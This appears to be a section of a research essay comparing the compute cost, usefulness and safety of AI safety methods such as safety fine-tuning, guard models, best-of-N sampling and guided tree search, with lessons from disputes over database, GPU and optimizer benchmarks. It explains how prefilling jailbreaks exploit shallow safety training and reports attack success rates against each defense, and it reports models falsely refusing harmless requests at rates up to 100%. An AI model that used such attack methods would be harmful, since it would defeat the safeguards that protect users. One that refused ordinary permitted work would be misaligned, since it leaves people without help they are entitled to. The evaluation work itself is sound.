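An average over several tests can also hide a serious loss on one of them. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that the same kind of preference training changed performance on an information-extraction task by no more than five points but severely damaged performance on a routing task. A company should therefore test the abilities its customers use. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming that one must fall when the other rises.

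Newer methods try to avoid the loss. At each training step, *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates a safety gradient s and a reasoning gradient r, each of which gives a direction in which to change the weights. If the two conflict, meaning their inner product is negative, it removes the part of s that works against reasoning by replacing s with s − (s·r / r·r) r. To a first approximation, the safety part of the update then can't make reasoning worse.

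On a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, this training raised the average safety score from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average score for general ability fell from 65.5 to 64.8. The score on one coding test fell further, from 39.8 to 33.7. On the 14-billion-parameter version, general ability rose by half a point. The loss of capability from safety training therefore varies, and a comparison that uses an old fine-tuning method may make training look worse than it needs to.

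### Harmless requests refused

False refusals make a model less useful too, and tests of mathematics or coding won't detect them. Sun and colleagues also measured false refusals on three sets of harmless requests, many of which sound dangerous. They compared their method with earlier ways of fine-tuning reasoning models, including SafeChain, STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1.

| Seven-billion-parameter model | False refusals | Safety score |
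|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 4.7% | 51.7 |
| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3 |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 64.7% | 97.1 |
| SAVeR², with harmless examples in training | 22.3% | 96.1 |
| SAVeR², without them | 47.7% | 99.0 |

Leaving training costs aside, three of these models dominate the rest: SafeChain and the two versions of SAVeR². Moving from SafeChain to SAVeR² with harmless examples adds 37 points of safety, with about half a point more false refusals per point of safety. Leaving out the harmless examples adds only three more points of safety, with nearly nine points more false refusals per point of safety, so a company would need a strong reason to do it.

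These figures also weaken the claim that SAVeR² avoids a loss of usefulness. The safety scores in its main results match those of the version without harmless examples, so the nearly unchanged general ability seems to have been measured on a model that refused almost half of these harmless requests. Everyday users would probably see fewer refusals, because these requests are harder than ordinary traffic, but a fair comparison should take the scores for safety, general ability and refusals from the same model.

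Filters and other inference-time methods leave the chat model's abilities intact, but they can keep the model from using those abilities. *PrimeGuard* calls this trade-off between safety and helpfulness a "guardrail tax". In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), the guard model Llama Guard rejected 1.83% of 1,805 harmless prompts, while two other detectors rejected 0.06% and 0.17%. Those two detectors also stopped fewer attacks, so their lower rates of false refusal don't make them better guards.

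When harmful requests are rare, even a low error rate can produce far more false alarms than correct catches. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on prompts of which 57% were harmful. PolyGuard-8B, which had the best overall score for judging prompts, missed 9.6% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 9.1% of the harmless ones. It made about one false alarm for every 13 correct catches. If a service received 10,000 requests and only ten were harmful, the same error rates would lead PolyGuard-8B to catch nine of the ten and wrongly flag about 910 harmless requests, or roughly 100 for every correct catch.

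Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, attached different guards to an AI agent that carries out household tasks in a simulator and measured how many harmless tasks it still completed. Without a guard, the agent completed 61.9%. One guard reduced this only to 59.2%, but another, which wrongly stopped 26.8% of harmless tasks, reduced it to 45.2%. The second drop is about what one would expect if the guard stopped tasks regardless of whether the agent could have completed them.

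The attack results also show why harm is a better measure than detection. RoboGuard, which checks the agent's plan against safety rules, failed to intervene in 82% of attacks, while a version of Llama Guard that checks the written instruction failed to intervene in 40%. Without a guard, the agent caused the intended harm in 48% of attacks. It did so in 24% with RoboGuard and 20% with Llama Guard, a difference of only four percentage points. Many attacks that got past RoboGuard evidently failed for other reasons.

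A method can always reach a very low attack success rate by refusing nearly everything. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Google's Gemini models, the configuration with the best safety result refused 74% to 100% of harmless requests. If the functional unit allows at most 2% false refusals, that configuration delivers no units, regardless of its running cost.

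## Equal effort for both sides: what disputes over computer benchmarks taught

A comparison is unfair if researchers spend weeks adjusting one method and run the other at its default settings, even if both are held to the same safety and usefulness targets. It is also unfair to count the cost of equipment for only one side. Computer scientists have argued over both problems since the 1980s, first about databases and later about graphics chips, computer clusters and the training of neural networks. In several of these disputes, someone repeated the comparison on more equal terms, and much of the reported advantage disappeared.

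### What a database price must include

In the mid-1980s, companies that sold systems for processing bank transactions advertised their speed on TP1, a test IBM had developed. Nobody supervised the tests. *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998) recounts that sellers often quoted only part of the cost of the system that had produced the result. In 1985, the computer scientist Jim Gray and 24 colleagues proposed a stricter test. Sellers would have to publish the total cost, including five years of maintenance, and their systems would have to complete 95% of transactions within a second. Many sellers ran the new test but dropped the requirements that hurt their results.

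Eight companies founded the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) in 1988 to write common rules. Its best-known figure is price-performance, the total price of a system divided by the number of transactions it processes per minute or second. The members soon disagreed about which costs to include. Their second benchmark left out the users' terminals and the network, and opponents objected that this would make systems look faster and cheaper.

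The TPC (2023) sets out in detail what a seller must price. Several of its rules have close counterparts for safety methods.

| Rule for databases | Counterpart for safety methods |
|---|---|
| Price all the hardware and software in the defined system, with round-the-clock maintenance, for three years unless the benchmark sets another period | Count the verifier as well as the chat model, and the retraining that either needs when new attacks appear |
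| Price a one-time, stand-alone purchase, with no credit for earlier purchases | Price a guard model as if the company did not already own one |
| Charge for a whole component even if the test uses only part of it | Charge for the whole chip that a guard model occupies, even when it is idle |
| Leave out equipment that only generates the test traffic | Leave out the judge that grades answers for the study |
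| Leave out costs that are the same for every system, such as the users' connection | Leave out the original training of the chat model if both methods start from it |
| Publish an itemised price list, which an auditor or review board checks | Publish chips, hours, answers per request and settings for both methods |

Pricing a guard model as a stand-alone purchase gives every reader the same figure, but a company that already has a guard needs a second calculation to find its own marginal cost. The purchase price of a database includes the cost of the seller's failed experiments, whereas a company that fine-tunes its own model has to add the cost of its failed runs to the total.

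Even detailed rules leave comparisons open to dispute. Redmond Channel Partner's *High-end Microsoft Stack Cheaper Than TPC Comparison Suggests* (2003) describes two results from nearly the same 64-processor server. With Oracle's database and HP's operating system, it processed 824,164 transactions per minute at $8.28 for each transaction per minute. With Microsoft's software, it processed 707,102 at $7.16. But the Oracle price covered a three-year licence, while the Microsoft price covered a permanent one. With a permanent Oracle licence, the $8.28 rose to $9.44, which was 32% above Microsoft's figure instead of 16%.

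Oracle had followed the rules, which required the cost of three years' use. A permanent licence also keeps some value after three years, so charging its full price to that period overstates the cost. The recount is fairer mainly because it treats both databases alike. A safety comparison has the same problem if it compares a year's rent for another firm's filter with the full cost of a guard model that the company will keep for longer.

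The period over which costs are counted also affects the result. The TPC (2001) cut the maintenance that sellers had to price from five years to three, removed the terminal network from the price, and declared old and new results not comparable. For safety methods, a shorter period favours those with high per-request costs, because the fixed cost of training is spread over fewer requests. Readers therefore can't directly compare totals from two papers that use different periods.

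The council also had to deal with products designed for the test. In 1993, a consulting firm accused Oracle of adding a feature to its database just to raise benchmark scores. Oracle replied that it had followed the rules as written. The council never ruled on the accusation, but it banned such "benchmark specials" and began requiring certified auditors to approve results before publication. Oracle withdrew its results the following year.

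A safety method can also be a benchmark special. Best-of-500 took 145 seconds per answer in Ji and colleagues' tests, and few chat services could make users wait that long. Fine-tuning a model to refuse requests worded like the test questions would keep running costs low, but the protection might not extend beyond the test.

Even the full TPC price, which covers purchases and maintenance contracts, leaves out some of what a customer spends, such as the wages of the people who run the database. IBM's *Price and the TPC* (2010) warns readers not to mistake it for the total cost of ownership. A comparison of safety methods can likewise leave out safety teams' wages, especially if it counts only computation.

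### Tuning the code for both chips

By 2010, many papers had reported that graphics chips (GPUs) ran scientific and commercial calculations 10 to 1,000 times faster than ordinary processors (CPUs). Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010), in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, tested this on 14 common calculations, using an Nvidia GTX280 GPU and an Intel Core i7-960 CPU. They ran code that they or others had carefully optimised for each chip, and found that the GPU was only 2.5 times faster on average.

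The table compares four of the earlier claims with the ratios from Lee and colleagues' measured speeds. The earlier researchers used different chips, so hardware accounts for part of the difference.

| Calculation | Earlier claim for the GPU | After tuning both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating fluid flow | 114 times faster | 5.0 times |
| Pricing stock options by random simulation | 50 times | 1.8 times |
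| Multiplying matrices that are mostly zeros by vectors | 50 times | 1.9 times |
| Fourier transforms, used in signal processing | 40 times | 3.0 times |

Many of the earlier studies had compared optimised GPU code with unoptimised CPU code, and some had also compared a powerful graphics chip with a laptop processor. In the new tests, the GPU kept a large advantage on one of the 14 calculations, collision detection, where special graphics circuits made it about 15 times faster. The CPU was faster on two, including sorting.

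The recount also had weaknesses. Lee and colleagues worked for Intel, which makes CPUs. In *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth*, the blogger mrb objected that they had compared a two-year-old graphics chip with a recent processor. But they also left out the time taken to move data to and from the GPU, which favoured the GPU. The average also depends on the method. The 2.5 figure matches the geometric mean of the 14 ratios, which limits the influence of extreme values, while the ordinary mean is about 3.6, but both are far below 100.

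No council wrote rules after this dispute, but researchers can easily apply its lesson. They should tune both competitors, use equipment of the same class and age, and state which steps the timing leaves out.

Several experiments on safety methods show how much tuning can matter. When Kim and Kim dropped the stock refusal, their model answered 25 percentage points more of the harmless questions that sounded harmful. Comparing carefully tuned best-of-N with fine-tuning on a standard set of refusals would therefore make fine-tuning look much less useful than it could be.

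The reverse mistake is just as easy. If a researcher tuned SafeDPO but left the harm weight λ at zero in Chittepu and colleagues' best-of-20 method, they would wrongly conclude from the Beaver judges' scores that drawing twenty answers gives little protection.

Croce and colleagues' retests of image classifiers showed that the attacks need equal effort too. Standard attacks that developers have long used to test fine-tuned models may be similarly weak against a new filter or search method. The comparison should give the attacker the same number of attempts and the same chance to study the defense against both kinds of method.

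### How much hardware it takes to beat a simple program

Around the same time, researchers were building systems that spread calculations on large datasets over many computers. Their papers usually showed that a system became faster as they added processors. McSherry, Isard and Murray (2015), in *Scalability! But at what COST?*, asked instead whether these systems were faster than a well-written program running on one processor core. They defined a system's COST (Configuration that Outperforms a Single Thread) as the smallest amount of hardware it needs to outperform such a program.

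One test was PageRank, which uses the links in a network to score the importance of each page or person. The researchers used their own program on a laptop to run 20 rounds of PageRank on 1.5 billion links between Twitter users, then compared its time with published times for the same task.

| System | Processor cores | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Spark | 128 | 857 |
| Giraph | 128 | 596 |
| GraphX | 128 | 419 |
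| GraphLab | 128 | 249 |
| Simple program, data read from disk | 1 | 300 |
| Same program, links sorted, data in memory | 1 | 110 |

Three of the four large systems were slower than the simple program, and all four were slower than the improved one. In separate published measurements of PageRank, a system called Naiad needed 16 cores to run faster than the improved program, and GraphLab needed 512. GraphX was not faster at any core count its developers had reported.

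The 110 seconds don't include sorting the links, which took another 179 seconds. A single run therefore took 289 seconds, more than GraphLab's published time. Sorting is needed only once, so two runs on the same data would take 399 seconds, compared with 498 for GraphLab. McSherry and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons are not always fair, because they relied on other people's measurements and because a large system may offer things that a laptop program can't, such as continuing to work when a machine fails.

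They also found that poor design can make a system seem to scale better. When they removed wasted work from one program, it ran faster on every number of cores, but its speed-up from extra cores looked worse because it was faster to begin with. The same effect appears in Ji and colleagues' safety results. InferenceGuard raised Alpaca's safety rate far more than it raised the safety-trained Beaver's, yet Beaver ended up both safer and faster.

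A similar measure for best-of-N would be the smallest N at which it beats one answer from a competently fine-tuned model. In Chittepu and colleagues' experiments, twenty answers were not enough to beat Safe RLHF. Such an N may not exist, since Wachi and colleagues proved that drawing more answers can make some pipelines less safe. Researchers should also compare an inference-time method with the simplest inference-time alternatives. For instance, Chen and colleagues' single refusal example easily beat a method that generated and ranked five answers.

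Researchers who test AI agents, systems in which a language model works through a task in many steps, reached a similar conclusion. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) compared elaborate coding agents with simple strategies, such as calling the model again when its program failed a test. The simple strategies reached similar accuracy for less money, so the researchers recommended reporting accuracy and cost together. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which grew out of this work, runs agents through the same software and publishes each run's cost and score.

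The equivalent for safety would be a chart that plots attack success rate against cost for the plain model, the plain model with a fixed safety instruction, and a fine-tuned model. A new method that is less safe than one of these at the same cost has no advantage, however much it improves on the plain model.

### Tuning budgets for training algorithms

Disputes over optimizers are especially relevant because they concern how much searching each side gets. An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. The simplest is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Momentum adds part of the previous step:

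change in weights = −(learning rate × gradient) + (γ × previous change)

Adam, a popular alternative, also divides each step by a running estimate of the size of recent gradients, plus a small number ε. Users have to choose values for such settings, called hyperparameters, and usually do so by trying several.

In 2017, Wilson and colleagues reported that Adam produced less accurate models than SGD on every task they tried. They had tuned only the learning rate and how it fell during training. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, repeated one of these experiments and got the same ranking. When they also tuned momentum and ε, all four optimizers reached nearly the same error.

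The first ranking was suspicious because an optimizer that can reproduce another's behavior can't do worse than it if the search for settings is good enough. With γ at zero, momentum is identical to SGD. With a very large ε, and the learning rate adjusted to match, Adam behaves almost exactly like momentum. But the best settings may be hard to find. Across four tasks, the best values of ε spanned ten orders of magnitude.

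Some safety methods are related in the same way. Best-of-N with N equal to one is the underlying model, so a company that fine-tunes a model and then samples several answers can always return to the fine-tuned model alone. If a paper reports that the combination scores worse on the measure its researchers tuned for, they probably didn't tune it enough. But the combination takes more effort to tune, and a company with time for only a few trials may do better with the fine-tuned model alone.

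Researchers have proposed several ways to record tuning. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020) compares optimizers under four tuning budgets, the smallest of which is a single run with no search. *How much progress have we made in neural network training?* (2020) measures the total time to get a good model, including the search for settings. It also explains that the search method matters because an optimizer that often fails may still be a good choice if the user can recognise bad settings early and stop those runs.

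MLCommons, an industry group, turned these ideas into competition rules in its AlgoPerf benchmark. Entrants write a training algorithm, and the organisers measure how long it takes to reach a fixed level of quality on several tasks with fixed hardware. One set of rules allows a search over a declared range of settings for each task. The other, called self-tuning, allows no search outside the timed run. Any tuning then counts towards the measured time, so it should save more time than it takes (*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, 2023).

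*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) reports that five entries in the first competition beat the baseline when outside tuning was available, but under the self-tuning rules only the winning entry was competitive.

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) gives results for 13 self-tuning entries on an updated set of nine tasks. The optimizer Schedule-Free AdamW came first, although it reached the target on only six tasks. The second-place entry was nominally a newer optimizer, AdEMAMix. Its distinctive feature was due to phase in over 500,000 steps, but the tasks were expected to last between about 8,000 and 113,000 steps, so the entry was in effect a well-tuned version of the older AdamW.

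Kasimbeg and colleagues then tried 100 combinations of settings for each of four optimizers. The scores below are the time allowed divided by the time needed to reach the target, averaged over the nine tasks, so a higher score means faster training. The team estimated some of the times by extrapolating from the progress of unfinished runs.

| Optimizer | Best single setting for all tasks | Best setting for each task |
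|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| Muon | 0.93 | 1.97 |
| Single-worker DiLoCo | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| AdEMAMix | 0.58 | 1.40 |

Which optimizer did best on the same nine tasks depended on the tuning budget. NAdamW was best for someone who wanted one setting for all nine, and Muon for someone who could search separately on each. For someone who could try no more than five settings, DiLoCo had the highest expected score, because only 1% of its settings did very badly, compared with at least 70% for the others. Those percentages depend partly on the ranges the researchers chose to search.

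A safety benchmark could use both sets of rules. In one part, researchers would tune each method separately for each model and type of attack, within a declared budget. In the other, they would use one setting per method throughout. The second part would better match the situation of a company facing attacks it has never seen. It would also be harder for a method like EnchTable, which worked best within a narrow range of its main scaling factor.

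### Equal hours, operations or dollars

One difficulty with demanding equal effort is that people can measure effort in different units. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) counts trials rather than computing time, while AlgoPerf measures time on fixed hardware. Kasimbeg and colleagues also ranked the entries by number of training steps, and Muon and DiLoCo did slightly better on that measure because each of their steps achieves more but takes longer.

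The choice of unit matters even more for safety methods. In the earlier example of the company with an eight-billion-parameter model, a full fine-tuning run takes at most 1.26 million TFLOP. Trying 50 settings, each for a fifth of a full run, would take up to 12.6 million TFLOP.

Tuning best-of-N takes much less compute. The company can generate twenty answers to each of 1,000 test requests and score them all with its guard model, which takes about 208,000 TFLOP. It can then reuse the stored answers and scores to test any N up to twenty and any scoring rule that uses those scores. If both sides get 50 trials, fine-tuning gets about 60 times as much compute. An equal compute budget of 208,000 TFLOP, however, wouldn't cover even one shortened fine-tuning trial, which would take 252,000 TFLOP.

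Neither allocation is obviously fair. Equal trials give both methods a similar chance to find good settings. Equal compute reflects that fine-tuning takes more compute to tune, but it leaves fine-tuning at its default settings, the same fault found in the earlier recounts. Counting hours or dollars could change the balance again, because a safety specialist may spend a week writing better refusals while using almost no FLOPs.

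Some effort is almost impossible to measure. Choi and colleagues say they could not easily quantify the work behind their search ranges, because their first guesses drew on years of experience with these models. A research group that invents a sampling method will likewise know far more about tuning it than about tuning someone else's fine-tuning method. One remedy is to invite specialists in the rival method to tune it, as AlgoPerf does by letting entrants submit their own algorithms.

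Although effort can be measured in different units, researchers can still account for it by choosing a unit, stating it, and repeating the comparison with other units and with larger and smaller budgets. If fine-tuning wins with both one trial and 50, whether they count trials or compute, the choice of unit doesn't affect the conclusion. If the winner changes, they should report where it changes so that a company can look up the result for its budget.

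Reporting how much tuning each method received takes little extra work. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026), a comparison of optimizers for models that generate data by removing noise, states that each optimizer got 100 tuning trials on two datasets and 50 on two others. Each trial ran for 20% of the full training budget, and tuning and testing together took about 1,400 GPU-hours. The researchers retrained only the best setting in full.

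Counting a search of 50 shortened trials would raise the fixed compute for the company's fine-tuning run from 1.26 million to nearly 14 million TFLOP. The company would then need to serve about eleven times as many requests before fine-tuning used less total compute than best-of-eight. It could avoid most of that search by using settings another group had published, but a paper comparing the two methods should still report whose compute the search used.

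## The compute used by verifiers

A guard model's compute depends on its size, how often the server calls it, and how much text it processes each time. A guard model with one billion parameters therefore may not be a small addition to a chat model with eight billion. The number of calls and the amount of text per call differ greatly between best-of-N and guided search.

### Best-of-N

Suppose the chat model has P parameters, the verifier has Q, and each answer has T tokens. At 2 FLOPs per parameter for every token, writing N answers takes 2PNT FLOPs. The verifier reads each answer once, which takes another 2QNT. The total is:

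2NT(P + Q)

The verifier's share is Q/(P + Q), however many answers the server draws. With eight billion and one billion parameters, it is about 11%.

The formula leaves out the compute used to read the request. In the company's best-of-eight system, the chat model reads the request once and the guard reads it eight times, which brings the total to 88 TFLOP instead of the 72 the formula gives. A guard model may also have to read a long set of instructions on every call. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) counted the tokens that different defenses add and found that Llama Guard had one of the two largest overheads, mainly because of its prompts.

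Verifiers can be as large as the model that generates the answers. Wachi and colleagues sampled answers from a 7-billion-parameter model, filtered them with an 8-billion-parameter guard, and ranked the rest with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. If both verifiers read every answer, they use about two-thirds of the total compute.

### Tree search

Beam search, a simple kind of tree search, keeps a fixed number of partial answers, B. At each step, it considers K possible next tokens for each one. The verifier scores all the extended answers, and the search keeps the best B. Over T steps, the chat model processes BT tokens, but the verifier runs BKT times. If both models store their earlier results and process only the newest token, the total is:

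2BT(P + KQ)

With eight candidates per step, the one-billion-parameter guard uses as much compute as the eight-billion-parameter chat model. Chittepu and colleagues considered 50 candidates at every step, and with that many the guard would use about six times as much compute as the chat model.

Without stored results, the verifier needs far more compute because it must reread the whole text for each of k candidates at each of m steps. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) explains that the number of tokens processed is then proportional to km². The verifier's part of the total rises from 2BKQT to BKQT(T + 1). The table shows the compute for each answer that the server samples or keeps in the search, excluding the request.

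| | 32-token answer | 500-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.5 TFLOP | 8 TFLOP |
| Guard, best-of-N | 0.06 TFLOP | 1 TFLOP |
| Guard, beam search with four candidates, results stored | 0.26 TFLOP | 4 TFLOP |
| Guard, beam search with four candidates, text reread each time | 4.2 TFLOP | 1,002 TFLOP |

Monte Carlo tree search may generate several tokens ahead before it scores a candidate continuation. The chat model then also uses 2P FLOPs for each token that the search later discards.

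### Tree search against a jailbreak

*SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these searches use compute efficiently to improve safety. It used Llama 3 8B as the chat model and Llama Guard 3 1B as the verifier, and limited answers to 32 tokens.

The attacks were prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the first few words of a compliant answer and makes the model continue. They often work because safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, as Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) showed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Once a model is past the point where it would normally refuse, it tends to keep answering. Qiu and colleagues prefilled ten tokens from Qi and colleagues' collection of harmful answers.

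At about 90 TFLOP per request, the attack succeeded around 50% of the time against best-of-N, 70% against beam search and 80% against Monte Carlo tree search. This was surprising because both tree searches do well on mathematical problems. Qiu and colleagues attribute the higher attack success rates to repeated verifier calls, which leave less compute for exploring answers. They also point out that mathematical problems have a fixed answer, so a search can take a majority vote among its results, which isn't possible with open-ended answers to harmful requests.

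The tree searches' settings may explain part of the gap. Qiu and colleagues used the settings that the searches' developers had suggested, and do not report tuning them for safety.

### An efficiency score with an adjustable limit

Qiu and colleagues also concluded that exploring more makes tree search less efficient. They measured efficiency with this score:

log(limit ÷ TFLOP) ÷ attack success rate

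The paper sets the limit, an upper bound on compute, by hand at 500 TFLOP for beam search and 100 TFLOP for Monte Carlo tree search, and gives no reason for either number. Using the natural logarithm reproduces the published scores, so anyone can recalculate them with a different limit.

| Search | TFLOP | Attack success rate | Published score | Score with a limit of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
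| Beam search, two candidates | 122.1 | 78.1% | 1.80 | 5.64 |
| Beam search, four candidates | 319.5 | 56.2% | 0.80 | 6.12 |
| Monte Carlo, no lookahead | 80.7 | 90.6% | 0.24 | 5.32 |
| Monte Carlo, two steps of lookahead | 86.9 | 87.5% | 0.16 | 5.42 |

With the higher limit, more exploration looks better for both searches. The order reverses at about 3,800 TFLOP for beam search and 700 TFLOP for Monte Carlo tree search. The searches themselves don't change at those points, so the score can't show which one is more efficient.

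The score also rewards having no defense, because an undefended model uses very little compute and its attack success rate can't exceed 100%. With a limit of 500, if an undefended answer takes 2 TFLOP and the attack succeeds 90% of the time, the score is about 6.1. Qiu and colleagues' own method, which cut the rate to about 41% with roughly 60 TFLOP, would score only 5.2.

The sample was also small. Qiu and colleagues ran these tests on a tenth of Qi and colleagues' 330 prompts. All four attack success rates are multiples of 1/32, which suggests that they used 32 prompts. If so, the attack succeeded 29 times without lookahead and 28 times with it, so the claim about Monte Carlo tree search depends on a single prompt. The two beam searches differ by seven prompts, which is more substantial.

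An incremental ratio describes the beam searches better. Going from two candidates to four took 197 more TFLOP and cut attack success by 22 percentage points, or about 9 TFLOP per point. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the alternatives. Best-of-N reached about 50% attack success with 90 TFLOP, so we can tell without the efficiency score that it was safer and used less compute than either beam search.

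### Scoring every next token at once

Qiu and colleagues' remedy was a new reward model that scores every possible next token in a single call, instead of giving one score for one partial answer. This removes the factor K from the formula, so beam search uses 2BT(P + Q) of compute, the same as best-of-N with B answers. The server can then guide the search at every token with roughly the compute it would need to check finished answers. Qiu and colleagues also store the results for any opening that several partial answers share, so that the models process it only once.

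To train the new model, Qiu and colleagues ran Llama Guard over partial conversations from a public dataset and recorded 4 million scores. They then fine-tuned a copy of Llama Guard to predict the score after each next token in the data. Its predictions are unreliable for tokens that never appear in the data, so the search is not allowed to choose them. These include non-English tokens, and excluding them could be a serious restriction for a chatbot that serves people in many languages. They did not test harmless requests.

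The comparison used the full set of 330 prompts and 200 prompts from another collection, Ai2 Refusals. Each defense had the same average compute as best-of-32.

| Defense | Attack success, Ai2 Refusals | Attack success, Qi and colleagues' prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| SAFFRON-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

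The larger sample confirms that best-of-N beat the older tree searches. SAFFRON-1 beat best-of-N by a wide margin, using roughly 60 TFLOP to reduce attack success to about 40%, compared with roughly 190 TFLOP for best-of-N.

Additional compute brought smaller gains as the search widened. Keeping 16 partial answers reduced attack success on Qi and colleagues' prompts to 49.7%, keeping 32 reduced it to 38.2%, and keeping 64 reduced it to 33.6%. Compute roughly doubles with each doubling of width and is about 60 TFLOP at a width of 32, so going from 16 to 32 took about 2.6 TFLOP per percentage point of reduction, and going from 32 to 64 took about 13. An answer that looks safe after 32 tokens could also become harmful later, so longer answers need to be tested separately.

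The simple formula underestimates the compute in these experiments. For best-of-32 with 32-token answers, it gives 18.4 TFLOP, while a comment on the *Saffron-1* page on Hugging Face gives 59.7 TFLOP for the matched budget. The difference would correspond to about 70 extra tokens per answer if both models reread the request every time, or about 650 if only the guard did. When answers are this short, processing the surrounding text can take more compute than processing the answer.

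Earlier researchers had used the same kind of verifier. *GenARM* (2024) describes a reward model that scores next tokens directly, and one version of it was trained for harmlessness. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens, 2024) compares a slow verifier that needs one call per candidate with a fast one that needs a single call for all of them. When trained to imitate the slow verifier, the fast one did about as well at reducing toxic language and controlling sentiment.

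They also showed that the fast verifier can produce only a limited number of independent patterns of scores, because it represents the text so far as a list of d numbers and calculates each token's score from that list with a fixed linear function. In one of their examples, a rule allows some combinations of first and last names and forbids others. With enough names, the fast verifier can't fit this rule exactly, however well it encodes the text. Reducing toxicity didn't require that flexibility, but rules about dangerous combinations of chemicals might. SAFFRON-1 calculates its scores in the same way, so it has the same limit.

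### The verifier's training

Qiu and colleagues report only the compute used to answer requests. They describe how they trained the new reward model, but not how much compute that took.

Their description allows a rough estimate of the compute. They used at most the first 128 tokens of each conversation, split conversations into partial texts, and shuffled these before training. If each of the 4 million scores required its own pass over an average of 64 tokens, labelling the data and training on it once would take about 2 million TFLOP. Processing all the partial texts from a conversation in one pass would take only about 32,000 TFLOP. They trained small added matrices, which reduces both figures somewhat.

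The higher estimate exceeds the 1.26 million TFLOP allowed for the company's entire fine-tuning run, so SAFFRON-1 may not save any training compute, even though it leaves the chat model's weights unchanged. Compared with best-of-N at 40% attack success, it would save enough inference compute to offset even the higher estimate after about 16,000 requests. However, a chat model that tokenizes text differently needs a new verifier, and the developer must then repeat the training.

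Qiu and colleagues also ran a fine-tuned model, but compared only the quality of its writing. The model was trained with Qi and colleagues' method, which uses answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. Qiu and colleagues criticise its repetitive wording and report that 81% of its answers (267 of 330) contained the same stock phrase about its programming and ethical guidelines. If those answers were genuine refusals, the attack succeeded at most 19% of the time, compared with 38% for SAFFRON-1 at a width of 32. The two may have started from different chat models, so this comparison is only suggestive. But the fine-tuned model needed no search, and the paper does not report its attack success rate.

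### More answers or more checking

A verifier can also write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, which takes much more compute than a single score. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, studied such verifiers on mathematics and science problems. The same language model, or a fine-tuned copy, solved each problem and checked the solutions. For S solutions and V checks of each, they estimated the compute as:

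2P × (tokens per solution) × S × (1 + λV)

Here λ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution. The fine-tuned verifiers could write twice as much as the solver, so λ was 2. Generating one solution and checking it 32 times therefore counted as the same compute as generating 65 solutions.

The alternative was voting, which uses all the compute to generate more solutions and returns the most common final answer. Earlier researchers had compared the two approaches at an equal number of solutions, which made the verifier look efficient. With 32 checks per solution, Llama-3.1-8B matched the accuracy of voting with a quarter as many solutions, but by the formula it used about 16 times as much compute.

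Singhi and colleagues then compared voting with the verifier at equal compute. Voting did better at low budgets, and the verifier overtook it only at high ones. The multiples in the table are relative to the compute voting needed.

| Model and test | Compute to match voting | Gain over voting | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school competition problems | 8 times | 3.8% | 128 times |
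| Qwen-2.5-7B, school competition problems | 64 times | 5.4% | 512 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B, school competition problems | 4 times | 1.7% | 64 times |
| QwQ-32B, harder problems from 2025 | 4 times | 2.5% | 16 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harder problems from 2024 | 16 times | Almost double | 256 times |

The last row shows why a developer might still use a verifier. On hard problems, the most common answer is often wrong, and a good verifier can pick out a rare correct one. Singhi and colleagues also worked out how to divide a growing compute budget between generating solutions and checking them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best number of solutions grew with compute to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per solution grew with compute to the power 0.39. With 16 times the compute, a developer should draw about five times as many solutions and check each about three times as often.

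These multiples don't carry over directly to safety, because a server can't take a vote among open-ended answers, but the verifier's compute still has to be counted. Two safety methods that each generate eight answers don't use equal compute if one checks them with a long written evaluation and the other with a single score. Extra checking also can't help when none of the answers is acceptable, which is why no weight on harm could meet Chittepu and colleagues' strictest limit.

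### When verifiers become cheaper

Many of these compute figures could soon be out of date because verifiers are improving. Singhi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a verifier could cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of up to 16. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) used a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that gives only a score. Scoring 32 solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model took 2% as much compute as writing them. A verifier that wrote out its reasoning used over 50% more compute than it took to write the solutions.

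Such progress could most easily weaken the case against tree search, because that case rests on the number of verifier calls. SAFFRON-1 outperformed best-of-N once a single call could score every possible next token. Results from 2025 with an older kind of verifier are therefore not a good reason for a developer to reject guided search today.

Reducing the verifier's compute helps best-of-N much less, because the server would still need 2NTP FLOPs to write the answers even if the verifier used none. For the company's best-of-eight system, a guard that used no compute would lower the total from 88 TFLOP per request to 72, compared with 16 for the fine-tuned model.

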